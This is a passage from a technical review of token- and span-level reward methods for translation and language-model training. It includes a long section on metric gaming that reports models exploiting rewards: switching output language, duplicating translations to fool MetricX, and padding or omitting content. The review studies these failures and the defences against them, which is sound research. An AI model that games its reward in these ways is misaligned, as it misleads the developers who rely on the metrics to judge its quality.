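| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning, but token-level rewards did no better than a sentence-level reward, even though they had scored 1.1 points higher on COMET-22 on this test.

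In a second evaluation, which used Tower's translations of the 2024 texts, training with token rewards led to an average score of 82.6, 2.3 points higher than training with the sentence-level reward. The gain was clearer for longer texts, which makes sense because a single score gives less information about each word in a longer text. Human judgements therefore support using token rewards for long texts, although the data are limited, and do not support using them for short ones.

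Ramos and colleagues also report that training was more stable with token rewards, citing a steadier rise in the average reward. But the two kinds of reward have different scales, and a rising reward shows only that the model's translations are scoring higher on that reward.

### Training directly on human marks

Human annotations can also train a translation model without any reward model. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used the MQM annotations from WMT 2020 and 2021, about 28,000 translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English. Their method, Training with Annotations, treats three kinds of text differently:

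| Text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Correct, before the first error | −log p |
| Marked as an error | −w log(1 − p) |
| Correct, after the first error | 0 |

Here p is the probability of the whole stretch of text, and w is the error's MQM weight, capped at 5. Training reduces the loss, so the model learns to imitate the first kind of text and avoid the second. Training ignores correct words after an error because they continue a sentence that the model should not have started.

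Treating each error as a unit avoids penalising the wrong piece of a word. In one of the paper's examples, a translation says "a blessing in disguise" instead of "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", and once the model has written that, "guise" is the natural way to finish the word.

Suppose "disguise" is marked as an error, and the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.6 and "guise" a probability of 0.99 after it. Penalising each token separately gives losses of −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 and −log(1 − 0.99) = 4.6, so most of the penalty falls on "guise", even though it was almost certain once the model had chosen "dis". With a single penalty for the whole span, training lowers each token's raw score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.4 for "dis" and 0.01 for "guise". The effect on "dis" is therefore 40 times as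 strong.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with others trained on the same translations plus human references. Lower MetricX scores and higher COMET scores are better.

| Training | MetricX, German | COMET, German | MetricX, Chinese | COMET, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Imitate all translations | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
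| Preference pairs (DPO) | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Imitate only error-free translations | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues built the pairs from total MQM scores, so DPO used the same annotations but not the error locations. They tried several ways of building the pairs, but for German, DPO still did worse than training the model to imitate every translation in full. This is evidence that error locations can help, but the comparison covers only one preference method. The translations also came from other systems, and DPO might do better on pairs of the model's own outputs.

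Filtering out every translation with an error was a much stronger baseline. It gave nearly the same scores, and the difference was significant on both metrics only for German.

In a German experiment without references, ignoring the correct text after the first error helped more than penalising errors. Adding the penalty lowered MetricX from 3.488 to 3.325 (lower is better), and then ignoring that text lowered it to 2.944. Neither step made much difference for Chinese.

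These results come only from automatic metrics, one of which, MetricX, was trained on the 2020 and 2021 annotations. The model was also small, at 602 million parameters, and worse on average than the systems whose translations it imitated. A model that is already better than those systems would have less to gain.

The method's advantage over reinforcement learning is that people supply the marks. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark their starting model's translations, its marks had a character-level F1 of only 19% against human marks. But the method's human marks are fixed, so they can't cover new kinds of error the model makes as it changes.

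### What recent translation models use

Google trained TranslateGemma partly with span-level rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with five sources of reward. MetricX, chrF and a general-purpose reward model score the whole output. A version of AutoMQM, trained on human MQM annotations, marks translation errors, and another language model marks phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use. The training algorithm adds the token-level advantages from these marks to the advantages from the overall scores.

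AutoMQM's rewards use the default MQM weights, which did not work for Ramos and colleagues. These weights may be less of a problem here because the overall scores can still penalise a translation that leaves something out.

In a human MQM evaluation, the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma clearly beat the Gemma 3 model it started from for seven of ten language pairs. For English to Marathi, the penalty fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The two models were about equal for the two pairs with German as the target, and TranslateGemma was worse for Japanese to English (13.4 against 11.6) because it mistranslated more names. TranslateGemma also had extra fine-tuning, so the evaluation doesn't show how much the span rewards contributed.

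Other recent models mostly use one reward per translation, even when error marks are available. *Hy-MT2* (Tencent, 2026) describes a language model that lists errors and deducts 10 to 20 points for each major one and 2 to 5 for each minor one. A translation that loses 15 points for a major error and 3 for a minor one scores 82 out of 100, or 0.82. If it is also 10% longer than the reference, a length penalty lowers the reward to 0.77. The training algorithm receives only this total, without the error locations. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses marked errors to evaluate the next version but doesn't describe its training reward.

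In *Index-Translate*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiply XCOMET's overall score by an adequacy score from Gemini 2.5 Flash, without using XCOMET's error spans. The reward is zero if the output is in the wrong language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, uses a reward that is half MetricX and half chrF++, a variant of chrF.

One reason may be the popularity of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Hy-MT2 and Index-Translate both use. GRPO samples several translations of the same text and compares their rewards. Suppose two contain "at most" and score 0.9, and two contain "at least" and score 0.4. The average is 0.65, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25 (before any rescaling). Training then makes the words in the first two translations more likely and the words in the other two less likely. These effects cancel out for "Take", which begins all four, but not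 for "most" or "least". Comparing translations therefore locates some errors without marks, although the words after "at most" also become more likely and those after "at least" less likely.

### Errors that an earlier word made unavoidable

Annotators mark the words that are wrong, but an earlier word may have led to the mistake. Suppose a model translates "Take one tablet" into German and starts with "Nehmen Sie einen". The German for "one tablet" is "eine Tablette", and "einen" fits only a masculine noun. The model continues with "Löffel" (spoonful), which is grammatical but wrong. An annotator would probably mark "Löffel" as a major error and leave "einen" unmarked.

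Suppose the model writes "eine Tablette" half the time and "einen Löffel" the other half, and never mixes the two. With the weights from Ramos and colleagues, the first phrase gets a reward of 8 + 8 = 16 and the second gets 8 + 2 = 10. If each token's update depends only on its own reward, the model can't learn to prefer the right phrase. Both articles get 8, so their rewards don't favour "eine". The model always writes "Löffel" after "einen", so there is no better noun to compare "Löffel" with.

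The problem disappears if each token also gets credit for the rewards that follow. Before the article, the expected total is 13. Choosing "einen" lowers it to 10, so "einen" has an advantage of −3, and "eine" has an advantage of +3. "Löffel" has an advantage of 0 because it was the expected outcome after "einen". The penalty therefore applies to "einen", where the translation went wrong, even though nobody marked it.

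The token-level REINFORCE formula uses only each token's own reward, while PPO's advantages also include later rewards. This may partly explain why, in the English-to-French experiment, token rewards improved COMET-22 by 1.1 points with PPO but only 0.2 with REINFORCE. That is only a guess, because the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Training with Annotations handles this case badly because it treats "einen" as correct text before the first error and makes the word more likely. A single reward for the whole translation at least affects the article, because, as *PAMT* (2026) explains, standard GRPO gives every token in a translation the same advantage. This is an argument for combining overall scores with marked errors, as TranslateGemma does.

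Concentrating the penalty on the first words of an error is a poor substitute. Outside translation, *Text2Grad* (2025) reports that concentrating a span's reward on its first tokens worked less well than spreading it evenly. This approach would also miss "einen", which lies outside the marked span.

PAMT has a model reason in steps before translating and rewards each step that makes the reference translation more probable according to a fixed model. This requires a reference answer, which open-ended questions rarely have. A developer could instead have the model complete an answer several times from each of several points and check where good endings become rare. That could reveal, for example, that a false assumption in the first paragraph caused an error marked in the fifth, but it would require generating and scoring many extra completions.

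## Preventing models from gaming the metric

A model trained on a metric's scores learns to produce whatever scores well, including output the metric overrates. Metric gaming occurs when optimising for a metric raises the score but human judges don't find the output better. It can happen without anyone intending it, and a developer who watches only the metric will see what looks like steady progress.

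### How systems come to be optimised for a metric

A model can learn to game a metric most directly through reinforcement learning and less obviously through filtered training data. For WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues supplied scores from CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, with most of the recommended training data. If a developer drops the low-scoring sentence pairs, the model learns to imitate text that CometKiwi scores highly.

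A translation system can also use a metric for reranking, where it generates several finished translations and outputs the one with the highest score. For example, Gowda (2026) had a compressed translation model produce four candidates and used a metric called Cometoid to pick one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the candidates to judge each other. The system treats each candidate y in turn as the translation and every other candidate y′ as a reference, then outputs the one with the highest average score:

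average score of y = (1/(n − 1)) Σ u(y, y′)

Here n is the number of candidates and u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y when y′ is the reference. Suppose A and B score 0.9 against each other, A and C score 0.6, and B and C score 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system outputs A. A candidate with an invented clause usually loses because it resembles none of the others, but only if the metric detects the difference.

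### Why the best-scoring candidate is often overrated

Suppose a system generates five translations of a sentence, and the metric scores some of them too high and others too low.

| Candidate | True quality | Metric's error | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −2 | 78 |
| B | 78 | +1 | 79 |
| C | 76 | +8 | 84 |
| D | 82 | −4 | 78 |
| E | 74 | −3 | 71 |

The errors cancel out, so the metric's average of 78 is correct. But the system outputs C, which the metric scores 6 points above that average, although its true score is 2 points below it.

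Picking the translation with the highest metric score usually improves quality if the metric's errors are modest. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top score among four candidates is 4.4 points above the mean, and the top score among 100 is 10.6 points above it. Half of each gain is real, so more candidates still give better translations, but the metric overstates the improvement by 2.2 points in the first case and 5.3 in the second.

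Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 100 is in the wrong language and the metric gives it the top score. The system will output such a text about 4% of the time with four candidates and 63% of the time with 100.

Reinforcement learning can game the metric further because it changes what the model generates. If the metric rewards a rare mistake, training can make the model produce it routinely.

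Researchers first saw these problems in decoding. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to look for weaknesses in COMET and found that it wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET on artificial examples of such errors didn't fully solve the problem. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings of MBR output and found that the metric used to choose the translations overestimated their quality, as did other learned metrics.

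Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). They found that choosing translations with a metric can severely distort the scores that the same metric, or a related one, gives to individual translations. Those scores then agree less with human judgements. Gowda ran this risk by checking the output of a COMET-type reranker partly with CometKiwi, a metric from the same family. The other metric used, MetricX, was developed separately but trained on much of the same WMT data.

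### What happened when a model trained on MetricX alone

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to translate between many languages using only source texts. Because they had no reference translations, the reward had to come from quality estimation, and they chose MetricX-24. They reversed its sign, so 0 is the best score and −25 the worst.

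The table shows how two metrics scored bad outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese.

| Output | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | 99.19 (printed as −99.19) | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | 81.06 | −2.05 |
| Chinese translation written out twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |

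The minus sign before 99.19 is almost certainly a misprint. The paper's other XCOMET scores are all positive, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, and according to its text, quality estimation gives a perfect score to output that repeats the source.

A MetricX penalty of 2 or 3, equivalent to two or three minor errors under MQM, is far too lenient for a text in the wrong language. In another example, MetricX deducted only 0.66 points for an English paraphrase that should have been a Chinese translation.

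Not every metric has this weakness. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi on untranslated source texts, the texts scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human references. Copying part of the source lowered the score about as much as leaving that part out.

The doubled translation exploits the metric's input format. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and when there is one, it follows the translation in the input. If a model writes its translation twice, the second copy takes the place of a reference, and the first copy matches it perfectly. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to do this in every output, but the larger models didn't.

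Training LLaMAX3 on MetricX alone raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%.

Liu and colleagues then added two checks to the reward. A language identification program tests whether the output is in the right language, after another program has removed passages that switch language. The second check matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If the source has m words, the translation has n words and the program finds |WA| matches, then

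precision = |WA|/n, recall = |WA|/m

and the alignment score is their F1. The full reward is

r = −25 if the language is wrong, otherwise MetricX score + 20 × F1

Suppose a 20-word source has a faithful 20-word translation in which every word matches. F1 is 1 and adds 20 points to the reward. If the model appends ten invented words, precision falls to 20/30, F1 falls to 0.8 and adds only 16 points. The padding therefore lowers the reward by 4 points even if MetricX ignores it. Leaving out half the translation instead would lower it by 6.7 points.

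The next table shows the effect of each part. The BLEU version here splits words into pieces, and XCOMET gives its lowest score to outputs in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length, tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
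| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

In the third row, the language check fixed the obvious failure and XCOMET rose by about 7 points, but BLEU fell well below its starting value. XCOMET was not part of the reward and used a human reference, yet this model scored slightly higher on it than the model trained with the full reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the low BLEU to added content. Average length alone doesn't show this, because the starting model's outputs were even longer.

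They chose a weight of 20 for the alignment score based on BLEU. On a validation set, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, while the MetricX and XCOMET scores got slightly worse. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. Copied source words match perfectly under the alignment score, so giving it too much weight may lead to a different kind of gaming.

Native speakers compared the fully trained model with the starting model in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and called 34% equal, which leaves 24% for the starting model. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence that the repaired reward helped, though it covers two of the 1,414 directions in the automatic tests. The judges also didn't compare the different rewards, so the evidence for word alignment is mostly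 BLEU and output length.

### Tuned systems at WMT 2025

The WMT organisers rank the entries with a combination of metrics before the human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding.

One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of 16 language pairs, but it was in contention for first place in the human evaluation for only two. The table compares it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the annotators rated best overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic rank is 1.0 in every row.

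| English to | Automatic rank, Gemini | Human score, Gemini | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Russian | 4.4 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Estonian | 2.5 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training caused the discrepancy. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it with rewards from XCOMET and GEMBA, which prompts a language model to judge translations. The automatic ranking for most languages included versions of both.

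Even so, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the smaller, open-weight systems. Optimising for metrics may well have made it better, but not by as much as the metrics indicated. Without a version trained on other rewards, we can't tell how much of its lead came from gaming.

Its worst mismatch was in Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first on automatic metrics but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. It wrote in Modern Standard Arabic instead, but so did several other systems, so this is a poor example of gaming. Still, training on metrics wouldn't fix such a problem, because a model gets no reward for switching to the right variety if the metric doesn't distinguish the two.

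Lavie and colleagues looked for a wider effect by removing the systems that developers might have tuned on metrics and recalculating how well each metric ranked the rest. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
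| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22's agreement with human judges improved, while chrF's hardly changed. The gap between the two metrics shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuned systems could explain most of COMET-22's surprisingly poor result that year.

The control complicates this explanation because it improved more than any metric in the table, though developers had little reason to train on it. Tuned systems may have learned a style that many learned metrics overrate, regardless of which metric they were trained on. Or the remaining systems may have been easier to rank. Some metrics got worse on the smaller set of systems, including one that fell from 0.466 to 0.374, so the change had other effects too.

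### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the language models' outputs rose at first and then fell. Increasing the size of the smaller reward models and the amount of data used to train them reduced the problem.

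For picking the best of n responses, they found that the true score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The variable d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the best of four responses gains 0.61, the best of 100 gains 0.82 and the best of 1,000 gains only 0.66. By then, extra candidates mostly add responses that the reward model overrates.

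*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall when training a language model to translate Chinese video subtitles. The reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the weaker model being trained, and was right 99.5% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's assessment of the translations improved at first and then declined. The translation model had started adding content that wasn't in the subtitles.

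That 99.5% is weak evidence of how well the reward model would perform during training. It had learned to recognise the weaker model's original faults, but training changed the outputs, so it then had to score translations unlike those it had learned from. A reward-model benchmark with a fixed set of responses has the same limitation.

### Retraining the reward model

To prevent gaming, RIVAL alternates between training the reward model and the translation model. After each round of reinforcement learning, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the translation model's latest outputs and some of its older ones. The translation model then trains against the updated reward.

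| Subtitle translation | GPT-4o's average score | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Updating the reward model helped in the second round. In the third, the CometKiwi score rose slightly while the score GPT-4o assigned fell, so retraining had delayed the problem without eliminating it. GPT-4o is also a questionable judge here because it supplied the translations that the reward model treated as good, and it gave its own translations an average score of 4.00.

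For news translation, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, a crude measure of word overlap. In English-to-Chinese translation, this raised the third round's BLEU from 30.1 to 39.4 and its CometKiwi score from 71.9 to 72.6. Adding BLEU apparently kept the model from drifting too far from the references. All these scores are automatic, though, and BLEU was part of the reward.

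A weakness of this method is that the reward model learns which model wrote a translation rather than whether it is right. If GPT-4o makes a mistake that the trained model avoids, the reward can favour the translation with the mistake. Fresh human judgements of the latest outputs would avoid this but cost much more.

### Other defences

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. This is a sensible minimum, but the choice of replacement matters. XCOMET failed as an independent check in Liu and colleagues' experiment. BLEU and chrF have different weaknesses and are less likely to reward the same mistakes, though they may penalise a good free translation. If a learned metric rises while BLEU falls, developers should have people check the translations before deciding which metric is right.

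A held-out metric also stops being independent once people train on it. WMT 2025 included GEMBA in its automatic ranking partly to reduce the advantage of systems that used reranking, but some entrants then used GEMBA as a reward.

Combining metrics helps when their mistakes differ. Kovacs and colleagues found that human judges preferred MBR decoding with several metrics to decoding with one. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a model that exploited a reward for similarity of meaning by writing vague paraphrases or copying source words. After its developers combined COMET with BLEU, both scores rose. The rise is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model was training on both metrics.

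Combining metrics with similar weaknesses helps much less. Both XCOMET and MetricX would have rewarded the Korean translation in the gymnastics example, so averaging their scores wouldn't have caught the problem. WMT's automatic ranking combined five metrics for most language pairs and still overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT.

Disagreement between metrics is still useful for deciding which translations people should check. Kocmi and colleagues ranked all the systems' translations of each paragraph by each metric and divided the rankings into tenths. For 24% of translations, the metrics' placements differed by at least six tenths. Many of these differences must be noise, but a developer could send the translations with the widest differences to annotators first.

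Simple rules work very well against known failures, as the language check did for Liu and colleagues, although they measured the improvement with the same check they used in the reward.

Rules can also penalise correct output. At WMT 2025, a language identification tool flagged 13 systems that had translated into Serbian in Latin script, mainly because it confused Serbian with closely related languages such as Croatian. The tool recognised the same texts as Serbian when the organisers converted them to Cyrillic. A reward of −25 for output in the wrong language, as judged by this tool, would have trained those systems to avoid correct Serbian. A rule that every number in the source must appear in the translation would catch some of COMET's old mistakes, but it would also penalise converting "1 inch" to "2.54 cm".

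Another option is to optimise less. Liu and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence, picked the one with the highest full reward and fine-tuned on the chosen translations. This produced about 70% of the BLEU improvement that reinforcement learning did, but only 36% of the XCOMET improvement. Reinforcement learning may have been better in ways that BLEU doesn't measure, or some of its extra XCOMET gain may have been inflation. Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues used a small penalty like this in all their training, and it didn't stop the model from switching languages.

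Human judgement remains the final check, and WMT is relying on it more. In 2025, automatic scores decided which systems people evaluated, so an overrated system could take another's place in the human evaluation. The WMT26 organisers planned to have people evaluate every entry, except perhaps obviously bad ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

### Are marked errors harder to game?

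A reward based on marked errors would probably be harder to exploit than a single score, because elegant wording in one sentence can't offset a marked mistranslation in another. If the metric marks "at least" as an error, the model has to change those words or make an error that the metric doesn't mark to avoid the penalty.

Unfortunately, the second option may be easy. XCOMET can't mark missing words, so a model can avoid the risk of a penalty by leaving out a difficult phrase. The model can also increase its reward by adding unnecessary words. With the token rewards that Ramos and colleagues used, correcting "at least" in the lozenge sentence raises the total reward by 14, because each of its two tokens goes from 1 to 8. Adding ten unnecessary tokens that XCOMET labels correct raises it by 80.

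XCOMET's score of 97.90 for the Korean translation also suggests that its error marks would have done little to show that the whole text was in the wrong language. With a reference, two ninths of XCOMET's final score comes from these marks. If they count at least as much without a reference, a score of 97.90 means the penalty for marked errors was at most about 2.4, enough for only two minor errors.

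Nobody seems to have tested directly whether training on marked errors prevents gaming. Ramos and colleagues came closest when they compared token rewards with a sentence-level reward. On short texts, token rewards improved the metric scores but not the human ones. This gives no reason to think that marked errors prevent gaming, but the study wasn't designed to detect gaming. A better test would train one model on the errors a metric marks and another on the same metric's overall scores, then have people mark errors in both models' outputs at several stages of training.

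The clearer advantage of marked errors is that they make gaming easier to diagnose. Suppose annotators who can't see the metric's marks find 100 errors in a sample of translations before training, and the metric marks 40 of them. After training, annotators find 60 errors in new translations of the same texts, and the metric marks 6 of them. The metric's count has fallen by 85%, but the annotators' count has fallen by only 40%. The metric now marks one in ten errors, down from four in ten, so training has favoured errors that the metric misses.

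With overall scores, a developer would learn only that people and the metric disagree. The marks also identify the 54 missed errors, which the developer can use to retrain the metric or write a new rule.

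## Collecting span feedback for general language models

Metrics and reward models do much the same job, but translation researchers mostly work on metrics and language model developers on reward models. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two groups seldom read each other's work and so keep rediscovering the same problems.

### Two literatures on one problem

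Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on each subject, from 2021 to 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of the citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the works that reward-model papers cited were about rewards, policies or reinforcement learning. Matching keywords is a crude way to sort papers, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

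The separation matters only if one field has something the other lacks. To test this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, the quality-estimation metric from 2022, on the harder translation questions in a benchmark for reward models. The task in each question is to pick which of two translations people had scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares CometKiwi with the two language models that had done best.

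| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |

CometKiwi has only 550 million parameters, so its result for English to Chinese is impressive. Gehrmann takes it as a sign that the techniques reward models need already exist. But CometKiwi came last in both directions into English, and its average over the four directions is 68%, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per direction, and with so few questions a lead of 86% to 80% could easily be chance. The test does show that a small, old metric was a sensible baseline and that the benchmark's designers hadn't included one.

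In a second test, Gehrmann had language models judge whether news articles supported the summaries written from them. A metric trained on similar human judgements correlated at 0.59 with the human answers, and the best language model correlated at 0.50. But that model was right 74% of the time, and human raters agree with each other only 73% of the time. Some of the metric's lead may therefore come from learning the annotators' habits. Both tests used language models prompted as judges, so they are indirect evidence about reward models trained on preferences.

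Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but not to merge, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If everyone used the same few benchmarks, they would all optimise for the same flaws. Some reward models can't have a common benchmark because they enforce one company's policies, such as which requests to refuse.

### Three kinds of error, three rewards

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared marked errors with preferences as feedback on answers to factual questions. The model received each question with passages that contained the answer. Annotators highlighted the errors in one answer per question, and the researchers sorted the errors into three types. Each type has its own reward model, which gives rewards for text units of a different size.

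| Error type | Unit that gets a reward | Two annotators agree | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

They chose these units because annotators usually agreed on the larger unit but rarely on exact boundaries. The agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people giving that label at random at that rate would agree on 62.5% of answers, and 85% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.6.

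The first two reward models give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. The third scores the whole answer and learns from pairs in which one answer leaves out more than the other. Training uses a weighted sum of the rewards.

With these numbers, the model can increase its reward by padding its answers. A true but irrelevant sentence with a single clause earns +0.5 for being true and −0.3 for being irrelevant, a net gain of 0.2. The weight on relevance controls how much the model gains from padding. When Wu and colleagues cut that weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages, and its answers were 76% longer than with all three rewards. Without the factual reward, it gave short, direct answers and made up more of them.

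The comparison with preferences was fair on time and cost. An annotator took about six minutes either to mark one answer or to compare four answers to the same question in pairs, and the researchers paid about $1.65 for each task.

In a human evaluation of 200 answers, the model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a difference of 12 answers that could easily be due to chance. Training on marked errors evidently reduced the kinds of faults that annotators had marked, but it is less clear that people liked the answers more.

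Another result favours narrow questions. The reward model for missing information picked the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, while the preference model picked the answer people preferred only 57% of the time. These models were tiny by current standards, and a modern preference model would do better.

### Highlighting compared with choosing

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed annotators a question, a source document and two long answers from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone, because most of the work in either task is reading.

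Llama then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The training pairs came from the original and rewritten versions, with the later version in each pair treated as better. Human judges compared the resulting models, and the researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
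|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one passage fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all of them | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 169 points means the best model should beat the one trained on ranked answers about 73% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives the gain as 1612 to 1634, but 1612 is the score for the full rewrites.) The judges made only 263 comparisons, so the lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. An automatic judge found a larger lead of 253 points.

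This is the best evidence outside translation that highlighting is worth the effort, but it has two limits. Training on the original and the full rewrite did nearly as well as training on each fix separately, so the model gained little from seeing which change fixed which problem. The marks seem to have helped mainly by producing a better answer to learn from. The experiment also had no version in which Llama rewrote its answers without human marks, which might have closed much of the gap.

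Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this disagreement as noise, because the annotators weren't asked to mark everything and one might well accept another's marks. That is a reasonable defence for training on rewrites, but it would be a poor one for a reward that treats unmarked text as correct.

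*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that marking spans by hand is too laborious for the amount of data modern training needs. But if highlighting adds only 9% to annotation time, the objection applies almost equally to collecting human preferences. The paper describes two alternatives, which are to have a strong language model mark the text or to work out which words mattered from a judgment of the whole response.

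### Putting the reward on the right words

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark error spans. The task was to answer questions from documents without adding unsupported claims. On a set of financial questions, such claims made up under 3% of the words in an average answer, but nearly every group of eight answers included at least one with an unsupported claim.

The marking model extracts each factual claim, checks it against the documents and narrows a false claim down to the wrong words, such as the percentage in a sentence about revenue. Each token in those words gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens and N⁺ is the number of supported ones. All other tokens get 0. In an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets 2/40, or 0.05. The rewards and penalties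 add up to zero, so the model being trained can't gain by writing more true statements, and an answer with no false claims gets no reward.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on the financial questions. Informativeness compares the content of each answer with the untrained model's answer, which counts as 100%.

| Training | Answers without unsupported claims | Informativeness | Product of the two |
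|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 100% | 34.6 |
| One reward per answer, all or nothing | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3 |
| One reward per answer, share of claims that are correct | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
| Balanced token rewards | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Penalties for wrong tokens only | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Balanced, but penalising the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| Balanced, with 20% of wrong tokens left unmarked | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
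| Balanced, with 20% of supported tokens marked as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

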